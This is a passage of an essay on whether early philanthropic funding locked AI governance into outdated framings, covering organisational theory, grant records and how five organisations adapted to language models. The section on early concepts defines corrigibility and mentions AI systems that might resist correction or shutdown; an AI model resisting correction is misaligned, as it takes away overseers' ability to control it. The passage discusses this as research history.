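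Later researchers called the process imprinting. In *Imprinting* (2013), a review of this research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik define it as a process in which an organisation or person, during a short period of unusual openness to influence, takes on characteristics that reflect its surroundings and keeps them after the surroundings change. The classic example of such a period is an organisation's founding, but a merger or a person's first job can also be one.

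Imprinting would matter to a small institute only if its first director, first few hires and mission statement still shaped its choices seven years later. That seems plausible if the founder is still in charge. The risk also depends on how funders spend. Funding a dozen new centres between 2015 and 2019 would have produced a dozen organisations shaped by the same few years, while bigger grants to existing groups would have created fewer new organisations. Young analysts can carry their first employer's assumptions into later jobs, so the effect might outlast the centres.

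But imprinting preserves useful ideas as well as outdated ones. Some people in 2016 already expected AI to become far more capable and general than it was. An institute they founded might have kept that expectation as stubbornly as another kept its interest in drones, and so been better prepared for language models.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman's *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) treats rigidity as a side effect of success. Hannan and Freeman argue that clients, donors and officials prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. This requires stable routines, which are hard to change. Organisations without them close more often, so those that survive tend to be rigid. Hannan and Freeman expected rigidity to grow with age and size. They thought small organisations were more likely to attempt a major change, but also more likely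 to close during the attempt.

"Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (Hannan and Freeman, 1984) distinguishes an organisation's core from its other features. The core consists of its stated goals, its form of authority, its basic methods and the people it serves. Changing any of these is dangerous, because the organisation loses much of its experience and reputation and has to start almost afresh. An institute founded to study AI and public policy can move from facial recognition to chatbots without changing its core. For a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, a move to chatbots would mean a new goal, new allies and probably new donors. Inertia is therefore of little concern for a seven-year-old research group with 20 staff and a broad mission, but of much greater concern for single-issue campaigns.

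Hannan and Freeman also thought that fields often change because old organisations close and new ones open, even when no single organisation changes much. AI governance could have adapted this way even if every early institute had been too rigid to change, as long as money and officials' attention moved to new organisations. Long grants would have slowed this by keeping the old institutes open.

### How organisations change direction

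The best-known case of adaptation is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity famous for its March of Dimes appeals, which had raised money against polio since 1938. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, which left the foundation close to having no purpose. The sociologist David Sills, who had been studying its local volunteers, argued in *The Volunteers* (1957) that it was well placed to find a new one. Many volunteers valued the organisation itself and its way of working, not just its fight against polio. In 1958 the foundation's leaders announced that it would turn to other conditions, including birth defects, which later became its main focus.

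Sociologists call this goal succession, when an organisation that has achieved its goal, or can no longer pursue it, adopts another. The polio charity had the advantage of thousands of volunteers who could collect money door to door for any disease, and of a strong national headquarters that could choose the new cause. A policy institute can likewise use its skill in writing briefings and its contacts in government for a new goal, and a director with 20 staff can decide quickly.

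However, the comparison fails in an important way, because the vaccine made it obvious that the old work was ending, while language models did not solve the problem of autonomous weapons or biased hiring software. A specialist in either could truthfully say in 2023 that the job was unfinished. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union may be a closer parallel. Joseph Gusfield's 1955 study, *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, describes how it held to total abstinence after Prohibition ended, although the middle-class public it had once led now accepted drinking. Its members still saw widespread drinking to oppose. Neither case shows how common adaptation is, and charities that reinvent themselves attract more attention than those that close.

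Staff turnover can change an organisation without anyone deciding to change it. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, about 21% of those employed in 2016 will still be there in 2023 (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Ideas probably change more slowly than staff, because founders tend to stay longest and choose the replacements. Turnover helps most when the new people come from other fields, as when a weapons institute hires a machine-learning engineer, who brings knowledge that another weapons lawyer would not.

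Funders can also redirect money. In the example with invented numbers, weapons led by 30 people, and recruits who preferred general-purpose AI still found weapons 10 units more attractive. A funder could attract six of these recruits to general-purpose AI by paying each slightly more than 10 units. The lead would then fall to 24 people, worth 48 units, which is too little to outweigh their preference, so others who shared it would follow without extra pay. Arthur's warning about subsidies still applies, because a payment of 5 units would not have attracted anyone.

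Funders can adapt only if their money is uncommitted. A grant renewed every year can be redirected as the technology changes, but it makes good people hard to hire. CSET's five-year grant, for example, covered the whole surge of 2023. A funder can allow for change by funding a broad subject, so that the director can reassign staff without asking. The funder also has to notice when the subject has changed, which Open Philanthropy was slow to do in technical research.

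### Policy windows help whoever has a proposal ready

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explained why governments suddenly act on some subjects they had ignored for years. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) summarises his theory as three partly independent streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem because of events and statistics. In the second, specialists develop proposals and drop those that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable. The third is politics, including elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when conditions in the streams favour action, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use it to attach a proposal to a problem.

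A proposal often exists before the problem it is presented as solving. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of urban public transport presented much the same trains and buses as an answer to traffic jams, then to air pollution when that became the main worry, and then to the energy shortage.

This gives some support to the case for early funding, because specialists need years to refine a proposal and get officials used to it. Someone who had spent 2017 to 2022 working out how companies should report accidents with self-driving cars could have offered ministers a reporting scheme for chatbots within weeks, and that scheme might have worked well.

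The same account supports the worry about lock-in. The years of work that make a proposal ready also fix its contents, and a minister who wants to announce something within days will not wait for a better one. A team with a finished licensing scheme for loan-scoring software would have had good reason to present it as a way to regulate chatbots, and an official might not have seen the difference. Public transport happened to help somewhat with all three problems, but a testing rule written for a program with one job may not work for a model that can do thousands.

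Kingdon's theory also suggests a problem with Flynn's advice to build careers and wait before choosing policies. People who followed this advice would have had good contacts in 2023 but perhaps nothing to propose. The best preparation would have been proposals that did not depend on a particular kind of AI, such as a duty to report serious accidents or a government team able to test new systems.

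### What studies of AI policy have measured

Schiff used Kingdon's framework to study 63 documents, about 2,300 pages in total, that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and later listed as its key strategic documents on AI. Schiff read them paragraph by paragraph, recorded the problems, solutions and framings in each, and counted the framing each document mentioned most often as dominant.

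| Framing | Documents that mention it | Documents in which it dominates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation and economic growth | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

No framing dominated in the remaining seven documents. Officials mentioned ethics almost everywhere, but often in the introduction or as a way to win public trust so that people would adopt AI. Four familiar measures made up 53% of the solutions: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. Public warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking hardly appeared. This counts somewhat against habryka's suggestion that the field could have got people to listen as early as 2015, although a well-funded campaign might have had more effect than a few celebrities.

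If any early framing became entrenched in Washington, it was probably the one about growth and technological leadership. Philanthropists who feared catastrophe had not created that framing, and they would have had to compete with it even with ten times their budget. Schiff also suggests that ethical concerns rarely became policy because some, such as redistribution, went beyond what policymakers would accept, and others lacked a technical method. In 2019 the government's standards agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but said it was unclear how. Schiff thought that advocates who could turn such concerns into concrete proposals might find a willing audience, which is a reason to value early technical work on policy.

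The study cannot show whether framings persist, because Schiff combined five years of documents instead of tracking year-to-year changes, and the period ended before ChatGPT. The documents came mainly from the executive branch, and one person did all the coding. The categories also do not distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI, since an official could write about economic growth with either in mind.

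R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the debate of May 2023, when senators and witnesses proposed new regulators and licences for AI, as far more fearful than the debate in 2025. By then there was somewhat more interest in AI's benefits. The change had begun earlier. Tech Policy Press reported that Senator Chuck Schumer put innovation and competitiveness first in the working group behind the Senate's 2024 report on AI. The earlier focus on innovation and competitiveness may have returned because it had never really gone away, or because companies had increased their lobbying. Either way, the alarm of 2023 had displaced it quickly, at least for a time.

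An experiment gives better evidence about what catches a politician's attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They ran the study in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released. Their article *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* reports that stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did.

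If a good story works as well as expertise, experienced specialists may have had less of an advantage in 2023 than both sides assume. A newcomer with a vivid example could have been heard without ten years of publications. That would weaken both the case for building capacity early and the fear that established groups would shut others out. But drafting a bill is very different from answering an email, and a legislator may need an expert for it.

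The experiment did not test whether first impressions last, and it is too late to run that test for 2021 to 2023. Researchers would have had to send some offices a message about weapons and others a message about hiring software in 2021, then send all of them the same message about language models in 2023 and compare the responses.

### Signs of lock-in and adaptation

Almost every AI policy organisation wrote about language models in 2023, whether or not its thinking had changed. Other signs are more informative:

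- *When the work began.* An institute that took up language models between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT moved before most of the attention did.
- *Whether its remedies changed along with its subject.* If its 2023 recommendations repeat those of 2019 with "chatbot" in place of "algorithm", it was probably stuck, unless it can explain why the old remedy still works.
- *Whom it hired after 2020.* Engineers who understood the new systems suggest adaptation, while more specialists in the original subject suggest lock-in.
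- *Whether it gave anything up.* Closing a programme or withdrawing a proposal costs more than adding a page about language models to the website.
- *How it compares with newer groups.* If founding conditions matter, organisations founded before 2020 should have been slower than later ones to change their views on the same questions.
- *What it did to newcomers.* An institute that held on to seats on advisory committees, or persuaded officials that an old law already covered language models, could have left the field worse off.

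## What AI governance work before 2020 was about

The lock-in argument first assumes that extra money would have funded work based on the framings of the time. What those framings were matters, because an institute that sticks to its original subject loses little if the subject stays useful. Three records give a fair idea of them: a round of research grants from 2015, Open Philanthropy's governance grants from 2015 to 2019, and Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 list of helpful work. These records mostly leave out spending by governments, companies and donors with near-term concerns, such as Reid Hoffman's AI ethics fund.

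### Three records, sorted by subject

The Future of Life Institute ran the 2015 grant round, mostly with Elon Musk's money. The questions in its call for proposals included whether countries should ban some autonomous weapons, how the law should handle liability for autonomous systems, and how a society with few jobs could flourish. The institute also invited bids for a centre on AI policy. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 recommended grants totalling $6.7 million.

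The table counts each grant once, under the subject that its title and project summary suggest. The summaries come from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and, for two of the conference grants, from its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The third column covers the eight grants from 2015 to 2019 that Open Philanthropy guessed went more than 90% to governance. The last column covers the 14 dated publications on Muehlhauser's list.

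| Subject | 2015 grant round | Governance grants, 2015–2019 | Publications on the 2020 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 ($137,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Bias and other harms of narrow AI | 1 ($200,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Law and ethics of autonomous machines and AI research | 3 ($422,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Job losses | 2 ($145,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Competition and cooperation between countries or developers | 0 | 4 | 7 |
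| Chips, skilled workers and other inputs | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Assurance of machine-learning systems | 9 ($1,560,000) | 0 | 3 |
| Advanced AI in general: policy, strategy and forecasting | 5 ($1,794,000) | 4 | 2 |
| Technical work on giving AI the right goals and values | 14 ($2,246,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Training for young researchers | 2 ($200,000) | 0 | 0 |

Someone else would sort a few items differently. For instance, Allan Dafoe's grants at Yale and Oxford are listed here under advanced AI in general but could go under competition between countries.

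Concerns about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and job losses drove much of the AI ethics movement, but these funders supported little work on them. The weapons grant made up 2% of the 2015 money, and no grant in that round was about discrimination. The one project on harms from narrow AI studied whether trading programs could destabilise financial markets. Open Philanthropy's money went mainly to national security. Its largest grant by far went to CSET, with the stated aim of improving advice to governments, especially on technological competition between great powers.

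Nine of the 14 publications on Muehlhauser's list date from 2020, and none is older than 2018. This could be because the earliest grants produced little, because research takes years to appear, or because Muehlhauser remembered recent work best. Whatever the reason, we can infer very little from the list about what an extra $10 million would have bought in 2016.

For lock-in, a project's subject matters less than how much the project depended on one application of AI. Of the 37 grants from 2015, 12 were for policy, law, economics or forecasting, and these totaled $2.7 million. Two of the 12 were each about a single application (weapons and trading programs) and together received 12% of the $2.7 million. Seven, with 72%, did not depend on any particular application. The other three, with 16%, fall in between: Peter Asaro's study of legal liability for autonomous agents, Wendell Wallach's workshops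 on autonomous machines and Michael Wooldridge's code of ethics for AI researchers.

That seems to count against the first premise, but it depends largely on one grant, the $1.5 million that the philosopher Nick Bostrom received for a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the centre was a response to worries about irresponsible governments and the "unprecedented capability of the technology itself", neither of which is specific to one kind of AI. Without this grant, the five less general projects would have had 63% of the money.

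### A general agenda for a small group

Dafoe's research agenda was the field's main attempt to say what it should study. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, calls AI a general purpose technology, a term economists use for inventions such as electricity that change many industries at once. Experts, the agenda adds, expected superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within decades. It divides research into three parts:

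- the technical landscape, meaning what AI needs as inputs, what it can do and what limits it;
- AI politics, meaning how companies, governments, researchers and the public compete and cooperate;
- ideal governance, meaning the institutions people would choose if they could.

The abstract for Dafoe's CISAC talk *Governing the AI Revolution* names an international arms race as a particular danger and says solutions are needed by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

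The agenda's first draft dates from July 2017, a month after Google researchers released the transformer paper, so it cannot have been built around language models. Someone who joined Dafoe's group to study how companies behave in a race could study a race to build chatbots without changing field. The agenda's survival suggests that a research group could organise itself before 2020 without committing to one type of system. It is poor evidence of foresight, because headings this broad can fit almost any development. The slides in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) list "adaptive" among the qualities of good governance.

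Few people were working this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said the group had almost a dozen people, and the institute's recruiters were already struggling to find more.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the 2015 grantees, had directly raised the problem of work becoming outdated. Cotton-Barratt, who received $119,670, did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same designs as the AI of 2015, and proposed a model of when to work on specific designs and when to build up general ability. Direct work on safety would be the better choice if human-level AI was close, and theory and capacity would be if it was far off. So at least some funders and researchers already knew in 2015 about the risk of choosing the wrong technology.

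### Two subjects that stayed useful

Chips do not appear in the 2015 round. By 2020, Muehlhauser's list included an analysis of semiconductor supply chains by Saif Khan, a researcher at CSET. The industry was unusually easy to map because Nvidia designed most of the chips used to train large neural networks, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sold the machines that print the finest circuits. LLMs ran on the same chips, and developers kept improving the models by using more computing power, which made such a map more valuable.

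Chips are also easier to regulate than algorithms because a government can count them and stop them at a border. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials needed facts like Khan's to write such rules, but they may not have relied on Khan's work. There is also slight evidence that interest in chips spread from trade and security into work on catastrophic risk. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* lists an undated Open Philanthropy grant of $50,532 that brought together specialists in large models, chip design and governance, but the site marks the entry as having failed its source check.

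Chip analysis was useful, but funders supported it before 2020 partly because they were interested in rivalry between great powers. Someone who thinks this rivalry makes AI more dangerous may regret that officials learned about chips in those terms. On that view, the framing that lasted too long was about China rather than narrow AI.

Assurance means having good grounds for confidence that a system will work safely once people use it. Suppose a bank tests a loan-scoring program on a random sample of 3,000 of its usual applications and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

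0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the bank can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this works only if future applications resemble the sample. The maker of an LLM has no sample of everything that people will ask, and 3,000 good answers about contract law tell it little about chemistry.

Researchers had seen this weakness by 2015. Percy Liang of Stanford, whose project received $255,160, pointed out that existing methods assumed one known set of test conditions. A self-driving system might do well in most conditions and arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster, and most systems could not detect when conditions had become unfamiliar. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for programs that would detect an unfamiliar situation, act cautiously and ask a person for help. LLMs made both problems harder, and the people who already understood them had a head start.

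Other work on assurance transferred less well. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, also with $200,000, was developing software that proves mathematically that a car or aircraft controller is safe. Platzer's tool had earlier helped to check a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Such a proof needs an exact definition of safe behaviour. "Keep the aircraft at least this far apart" can be made exact, but nobody has an equally exact version of "give harmless advice". The method still works for aircraft, but a funder who had expected it to cover all future AI would have been wrong.

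Some grantees later worked on language models. Long Ouyang received $99,750 in 2015 to study how a computer might work out what a user means rather than take the request literally. Given the request "a word that starts with the letter a", a literal program might return just "a". In 2022 Ouyang was the first author of OpenAI's paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, an important step towards ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who received $50,000 to study how AI could act as a human overseer would want, went on to lead OpenAI's safety team for a time. Campos and Schiff report that he then founded a research centre, which incubated an organisation to evaluate AI companies' systems. Both men were unusually successful members of a group of 37, and both did technical research, so they are weak evidence about what an average policy specialist would have done.

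### Rules for a single use

Product law often starts from what the maker says a product is for. A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays declares that purpose, tests the software on X-rays and shows the results to a regulator. Narrow AI fits this arrangement reasonably well, but an LLM doesn't because its maker can't declare a single purpose. One company releases the model, a second turns it into an assistant for clinics, and a patient asks the assistant for advice about a divorce. The first company could not test every use in advance, the second may know little about how the model works, and the patient is unlikely to check which uses a regulator has approved. The EU's AI Act began with rules based on intended use, and legislators later had to add others for general-purpose models.

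Of all the ideas from before 2020, regulating AI by its intended purpose fitted language models worst, but philanthropists did not invent it. European law already used a medical device's intended purpose to decide how strictly to regulate it, and legislators would probably have borrowed the idea for AI with or without grants. With more money, funders could have strengthened the idea by paying for campaigns to apply it to AI, or weakened it by paying lawyers to look for its gaps.

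Asaro's project was already studying an alternative. Liability law lets an injured person seek compensation afterwards, so nobody has to list the uses in advance. Asaro's examples in 2015 included shopping assistants that roam the internet without supervision, which is close to what companies now sell as AI agents. The project's central difficulty also applies to LLMs. The people who make and deploy such a system may be unable to predict what it will do, and the system is not a legal person that anyone can sue. The grant was for $116,974, and a larger field could have afforded many more like it.

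None of the subjects in the table became pointless when language models arrived. Heather Roff's weapons project aimed to define "meaningful human control" and build a public database of partly autonomous weapons. Both are still useful for weapons, though not for chatbots. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Autonomous Weapons* describes a project that would start with weapons and go on to wider legal questions about how far people should hand decisions to AI, so the original plan would have given its lawyers a way to move on to language models. Michael Webb's study of how to tax and subsidise an economy that is becoming fully automated hardly depends on which kind of AI does the automating. A retraining scheme for lorry drivers would have become outdated much sooner, although a funder would have classed both as work on job losses.

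### Early concepts that are still in use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford wrote most of the influential early articles on the dangers of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff find that three of the concepts the two institutes emphasised, "agents", "corrigibility" and "alignment", are still widely used by safety researchers and have reached policy. An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals. A corrigible system does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to.

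Some pre-LLM ideas persisted, and the reasons for them have become stronger, so it would be odd to call them a mistake. In 2015, when hardly any AI system could act on its own for long, MIRI received $250,000 to build simplified models of alignment problems, including that of a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, so whether they accept correction has become a practical question.

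Still, a word can stay in use after people drop the idea behind it. People now use "alignment" both for preventing a superintelligent machine from taking over and for getting a chatbot to be polite, so the word may be popular partly because it is vague. Campos and Schiff add that language models have changed some of the field's concepts. They also report the criticism that few members of the two institutes had a background in technical AI research, so the institutes' ideas might not apply to real systems. This was a reasonable worry. Both institutes tended to expect AI to improve in a sudden leap, while the researchers and funders who became prominent after 2015 expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems would be easier to solve.

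MIRI's methods had critics within the 2015 grant round. Bas Steunebrink, who received $196,650, argued that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines ran into paradoxes and relied on unrealistic assumptions, and proposed testing a machine as it gained experience instead. The same round also paid for some of the work Steunebrink criticised, including a $36,750 project to implement agents that reason about changes to themselves. Funding rival approaches makes it less likely that one will dominate just because it came first.

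GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts each institute's spending at about $1 million a year. If organisations this small could shape a field's vocabulary for two decades, low budgets did not stop their ideas from lasting. Low budgets may even have increased the influence of those already in the field, because few others had the money to offer a different account.

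### What a larger budget would have bought

All of this reflects the choices of cautious funders. A bigger budget, or a less careful or busier funder, might have led to a very different list of grants. Open Philanthropy was selective. When the Future of Life Institute asked for general support, Open Philanthropy gave it only $100,000 and expressed reservations about its plans (*Future of Life Institute General Support*). Open Philanthropy's governance spending also depended on how much time its staff had and which opportunities they found.

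The 2015 round gives some idea of what else funders could have supported. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million, and the Future of Life Institute left some $98 million of that unfunded. If governance had the same share of the unfunded requests as of the winning grants, it would have made up about $40 million of them, or about $23 million if Bostrom's centre is left out. A single call in 2015 might therefore have absorbed a good part of the extra $80 million to $180 million. But the unsuccessful proposals may have been poor. Some of the money would also have made existing projects larger without adding new subjects, since Open Philanthropy notes that some applicants were unhappy about a decision to reduce the average grant to fund more projects.

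In 2015 the Future of Life Institute helped to launch three open letters. The one calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons had more than 22,000 signatures by the end of the year, compared with more than 8,600 for the one on beneficial AI and about 1,000 for the one on the digital economy. A donor who wanted to spend quickly on a campaign would have found the most support for a weapons ban, so the small share of weapons work in the grant records is no guide to what campaign money would have funded.

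Open Philanthropy's expansion in 2020 is a better test of what more money for research and advice would have done. Of that year's 14 grants that went almost wholly to governance, at least eight went to organisations that work mainly on security or foreign policy, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Three grants supported work on assurance, two for the researcher Andrew Lohn (one of them through RAND) and one to the consultancy WestExec. None of the recipients was a labour or civil-rights group. This funder's faster spending apparently supported more work with the security framing, along with some technical work that would transfer to language models. Another funder might have favoured work on bias or jobs.

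We can use the 2015 figures to estimate roughly what a less selective expansion would have done. If the $2.7 million for policy, law, economics and forecasting had been five times as large, and 63% of the extra $10.8 million had gone to less general work, the same share as among the smaller projects, spending on less general work would have risen from $0.8 million to $7.6 million. Spending on general work, the kind most likely to stay useful, would have roughly tripled, from $1.9 million to $5.9 million, but its share of the total would have fallen from 72% to 44%.

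A critic of heavy funding can cite the falling share, and a supporter can cite the larger amount. The falling share would have done damage only if the additional weapons lawyers and robot ethicists had hindered everyone else, for example by controlling hiring and choosing who spoke for the field.

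## Governance organisations funded before 2020 and what they did next

Grant records show what early money bought. This section follows five recipients through the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and the surge of 2023 to see whether they kept to their original subjects. They qualify because they were active and had funding before 2020, regardless of what happened to them afterwards.

Two of the five organisations mainly do research: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Allan Dafoe's group at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and campaigns. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative is the MIT and Harvard fund to which Reid Hoffman gave $10 million.

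| Organisation | Early money | Original remit | First substantial work on language models | In 2023 | In 2025 or 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | $55 million (2019) | Security and new technologies, starting with AI | May 2021 | Published a study with OpenAI and Stanford; testified in the Senate | Seven research teams, much of the work on China |
| GovAI | About $730,000 (2017–2018) | Politics and institutions of advanced AI | January 2022 | Proposed rules for the most capable models | Independent non-profit |
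| Future of Life Institute | $10 million (2015) | Extreme risks from several technologies | August 2021 | Organised the letter calling for a pause | Campaigning against superintelligence |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | No large founding grant | A treaty on autonomous weapons | None as a main subject | Campaigned at the UN | Still seeking the treaty |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | $27 million (2017) | AI in the public interest | None known | No known activity | Apparently wound down |

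Three of the five took up language models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when few politicians were interested.

### CSET and GPT-3

CSET's remit never limited it to one kind of AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* that CSET would make sure it was keeping up with policymakers' needs on AI before it expanded to other topics.

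CSET was among the selected users OpenAI first allowed to try GPT-3. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) used this access to test how well the model could write propaganda. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* covers six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at producing many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change. In a small test, it was reasonably good at rewriting news articles to suit a given point of view. In a separate test, GPT-3 wrote messages about sanctions on China and people chose the best ones. After survey respondents each read five of these, the share who opposed sanctions doubled.

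The study came out 18 months before ChatGPT. CSET followed it with a workshop in October 2021, run with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), appeared in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT. When officials started asking about chatbots, CSET could give them research it had been working on for over a year.

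This change of subject was fairly easy. Ben Buchanan had written a book on cybersecurity, and Andrew Lohn had studied how to gain assurance in machine-learning systems. Both could keep writing for security officials about the same foreign governments, and only the tool was new. They recommended acting against fake accounts and the other means by which a campaign spreads its messages, a remedy familiar from the response to Russian trolls. They kept it because their tests showed that GPT-3's writing blended in too well for anyone to police the text itself, so its familiarity is not necessarily a sign of lock-in.

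CSET's subjects have changed much more than its security framing. In explaining its founding grant, Open Philanthropy said that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and warned that the "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races more likely. It hoped CSET would give these officials better advice. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the centre held its first spring symposium in 2025, titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Its priorities for 2026 are, in order, analysing the American and Chinese technology industries, helping the United States use AI for national security, building a tool for mapping scientific research, and studying progress at the frontier of AI. The fourth is the only one close to Open Philanthropy's original concerns.

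CSET may have adopted its audience's worldview, as we would expect if organisations come to fit the institutions around them. It may also talk about competition because this makes its audience more willing to listen on other matters. In 2025 it held a private workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject it considers largely absent from policy debate. Under either explanation, CSET adapted easily to language models, but its view of who the adversary was changed little. A funder who cares mainly about accidents might find this more troubling than a few leftover papers on narrow AI.

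When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny, CSET's director, left. He left for the White House in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years for general support, on top of $8 million in January. The three grants add up to $101.9 million. By July 2022, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET had evidently stopped depending on one person, or Open Philanthropy had come to think so.

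CSET later needed other donors. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, is not among the donors CSET thanked for gifts in 2025, though earlier grants may still have covered some of CSET's costs. Google.org and Craig Falls each gave at least $1 million, and Eric Schmidt, Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums. Even a funder that chooses an organisation carefully in 2019 cannot choose its donors in 2026, who may prefer other subjects.

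### GovAI and the Future of Life Institute

Of the four organisations whose founding money can be identified, GovAI had the smallest budget, and its original interests most closely matched what happened. It had set out to study how governments and companies would deal with very capable AI, so language models gave it a concrete case of its existing subject. In January 2022 Toby Shevlane, one of its early researchers, published a paper on "structured access", which means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them a copy. OpenAI's way of selling GPT-3 was a leading example. In July 2023 GovAI's Markus Anderljung led a large group of authors who proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report information about them to regulators, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. Both the subject and the remedy were new, since nobody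 in 2017 had been calling for developers to need a licence to train a neural network.

GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, where Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. The institute closed in April 2024. If GovAI had stayed, the hiring freeze could have made it miss the surge of 2023, even with a broad agenda, willing staff and interested donors. Funders who wanted adaptable organisations had to consider employment rules as well as research plans.

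The Future of Life Institute shows that campaigners can take up new subjects. In 2015 it helped launch the open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By August 2021 it was urging EU legislators to cover general-purpose AI. In March 2023 it organised a letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It continued to work against autonomous weapons throughout.

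The institute kept its method of gathering famous signatories behind a short demand. It could apply this method to a new target because its founders had set it up to deal with several kinds of extreme risk, including nuclear war, and because a small group of leaders decided what it did next. Early funding explains only part of its later prominence. In 2021 the institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, far more than Elon Musk's $10 million. Its earlier work presumably helped to attract the gift, but an organisation with that much money would have been prominent in 2023 whatever it had done in 2015.

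### A coalition and a fund that kept to their subjects

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013 as a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch and other members supplied much of its early staff and leadership. By 2023 it had more than 250 member organisations, which had joined because they agreed on one demand, a treaty on autonomous weapons. To switch to chatbots, the campaign would have had to persuade peace groups, churches and disarmament charities around the world to agree on a second demand, and some of them knew nothing about chatbots. It kept the treaty as its goal but widened its message, and now campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", its term for machines that reduce people to data when making decisions about them. This could cover a language model that helps an army choose targets.

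The coalition had little reason to abandon its campaign against killer robots, so keeping to it was not lock-in. Weapons that select their own targets were a more serious prospect in 2023 than in 2013, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023. The coalition also seems to have done little to obstruct work on language models. It worked mainly through UN disarmament bodies, while the Bletchley summit and the White House's negotiations with AI companies dealt with a different subject and involved other officials. With ten times as much money, the coalition would probably have run a much bigger campaign without displacing anyone at Bletchley.

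The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative is closer to what critics of heavy early funding have in mind. It started with $27 million from Hoffman, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta, according to Harvard Law School's *Berkman Klein Center, MIT Media Lab collaborate*. That is more than the roughly $20 million that funders worried about catastrophe spent on governance from 2015 to 2019. If early funding for narrow AI tended to create a group of powerful incumbents, the initiative would be a good place to look for one.

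The fund's mission was broad enough to include language models, but its grants were much narrower. It committed its first $7.6 million to nine organisations (Berkman Klein Center, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*), for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles (MIT Media Lab, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*). *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the initiative's website, describes three slightly wider areas: the use of automated systems by courts and other public bodies, the quality of public information, and how people interact with autonomous machines. It calls these among the most important "near-term" uses of machine learning, and mentions neither language models nor anything the initiative did in 2023.

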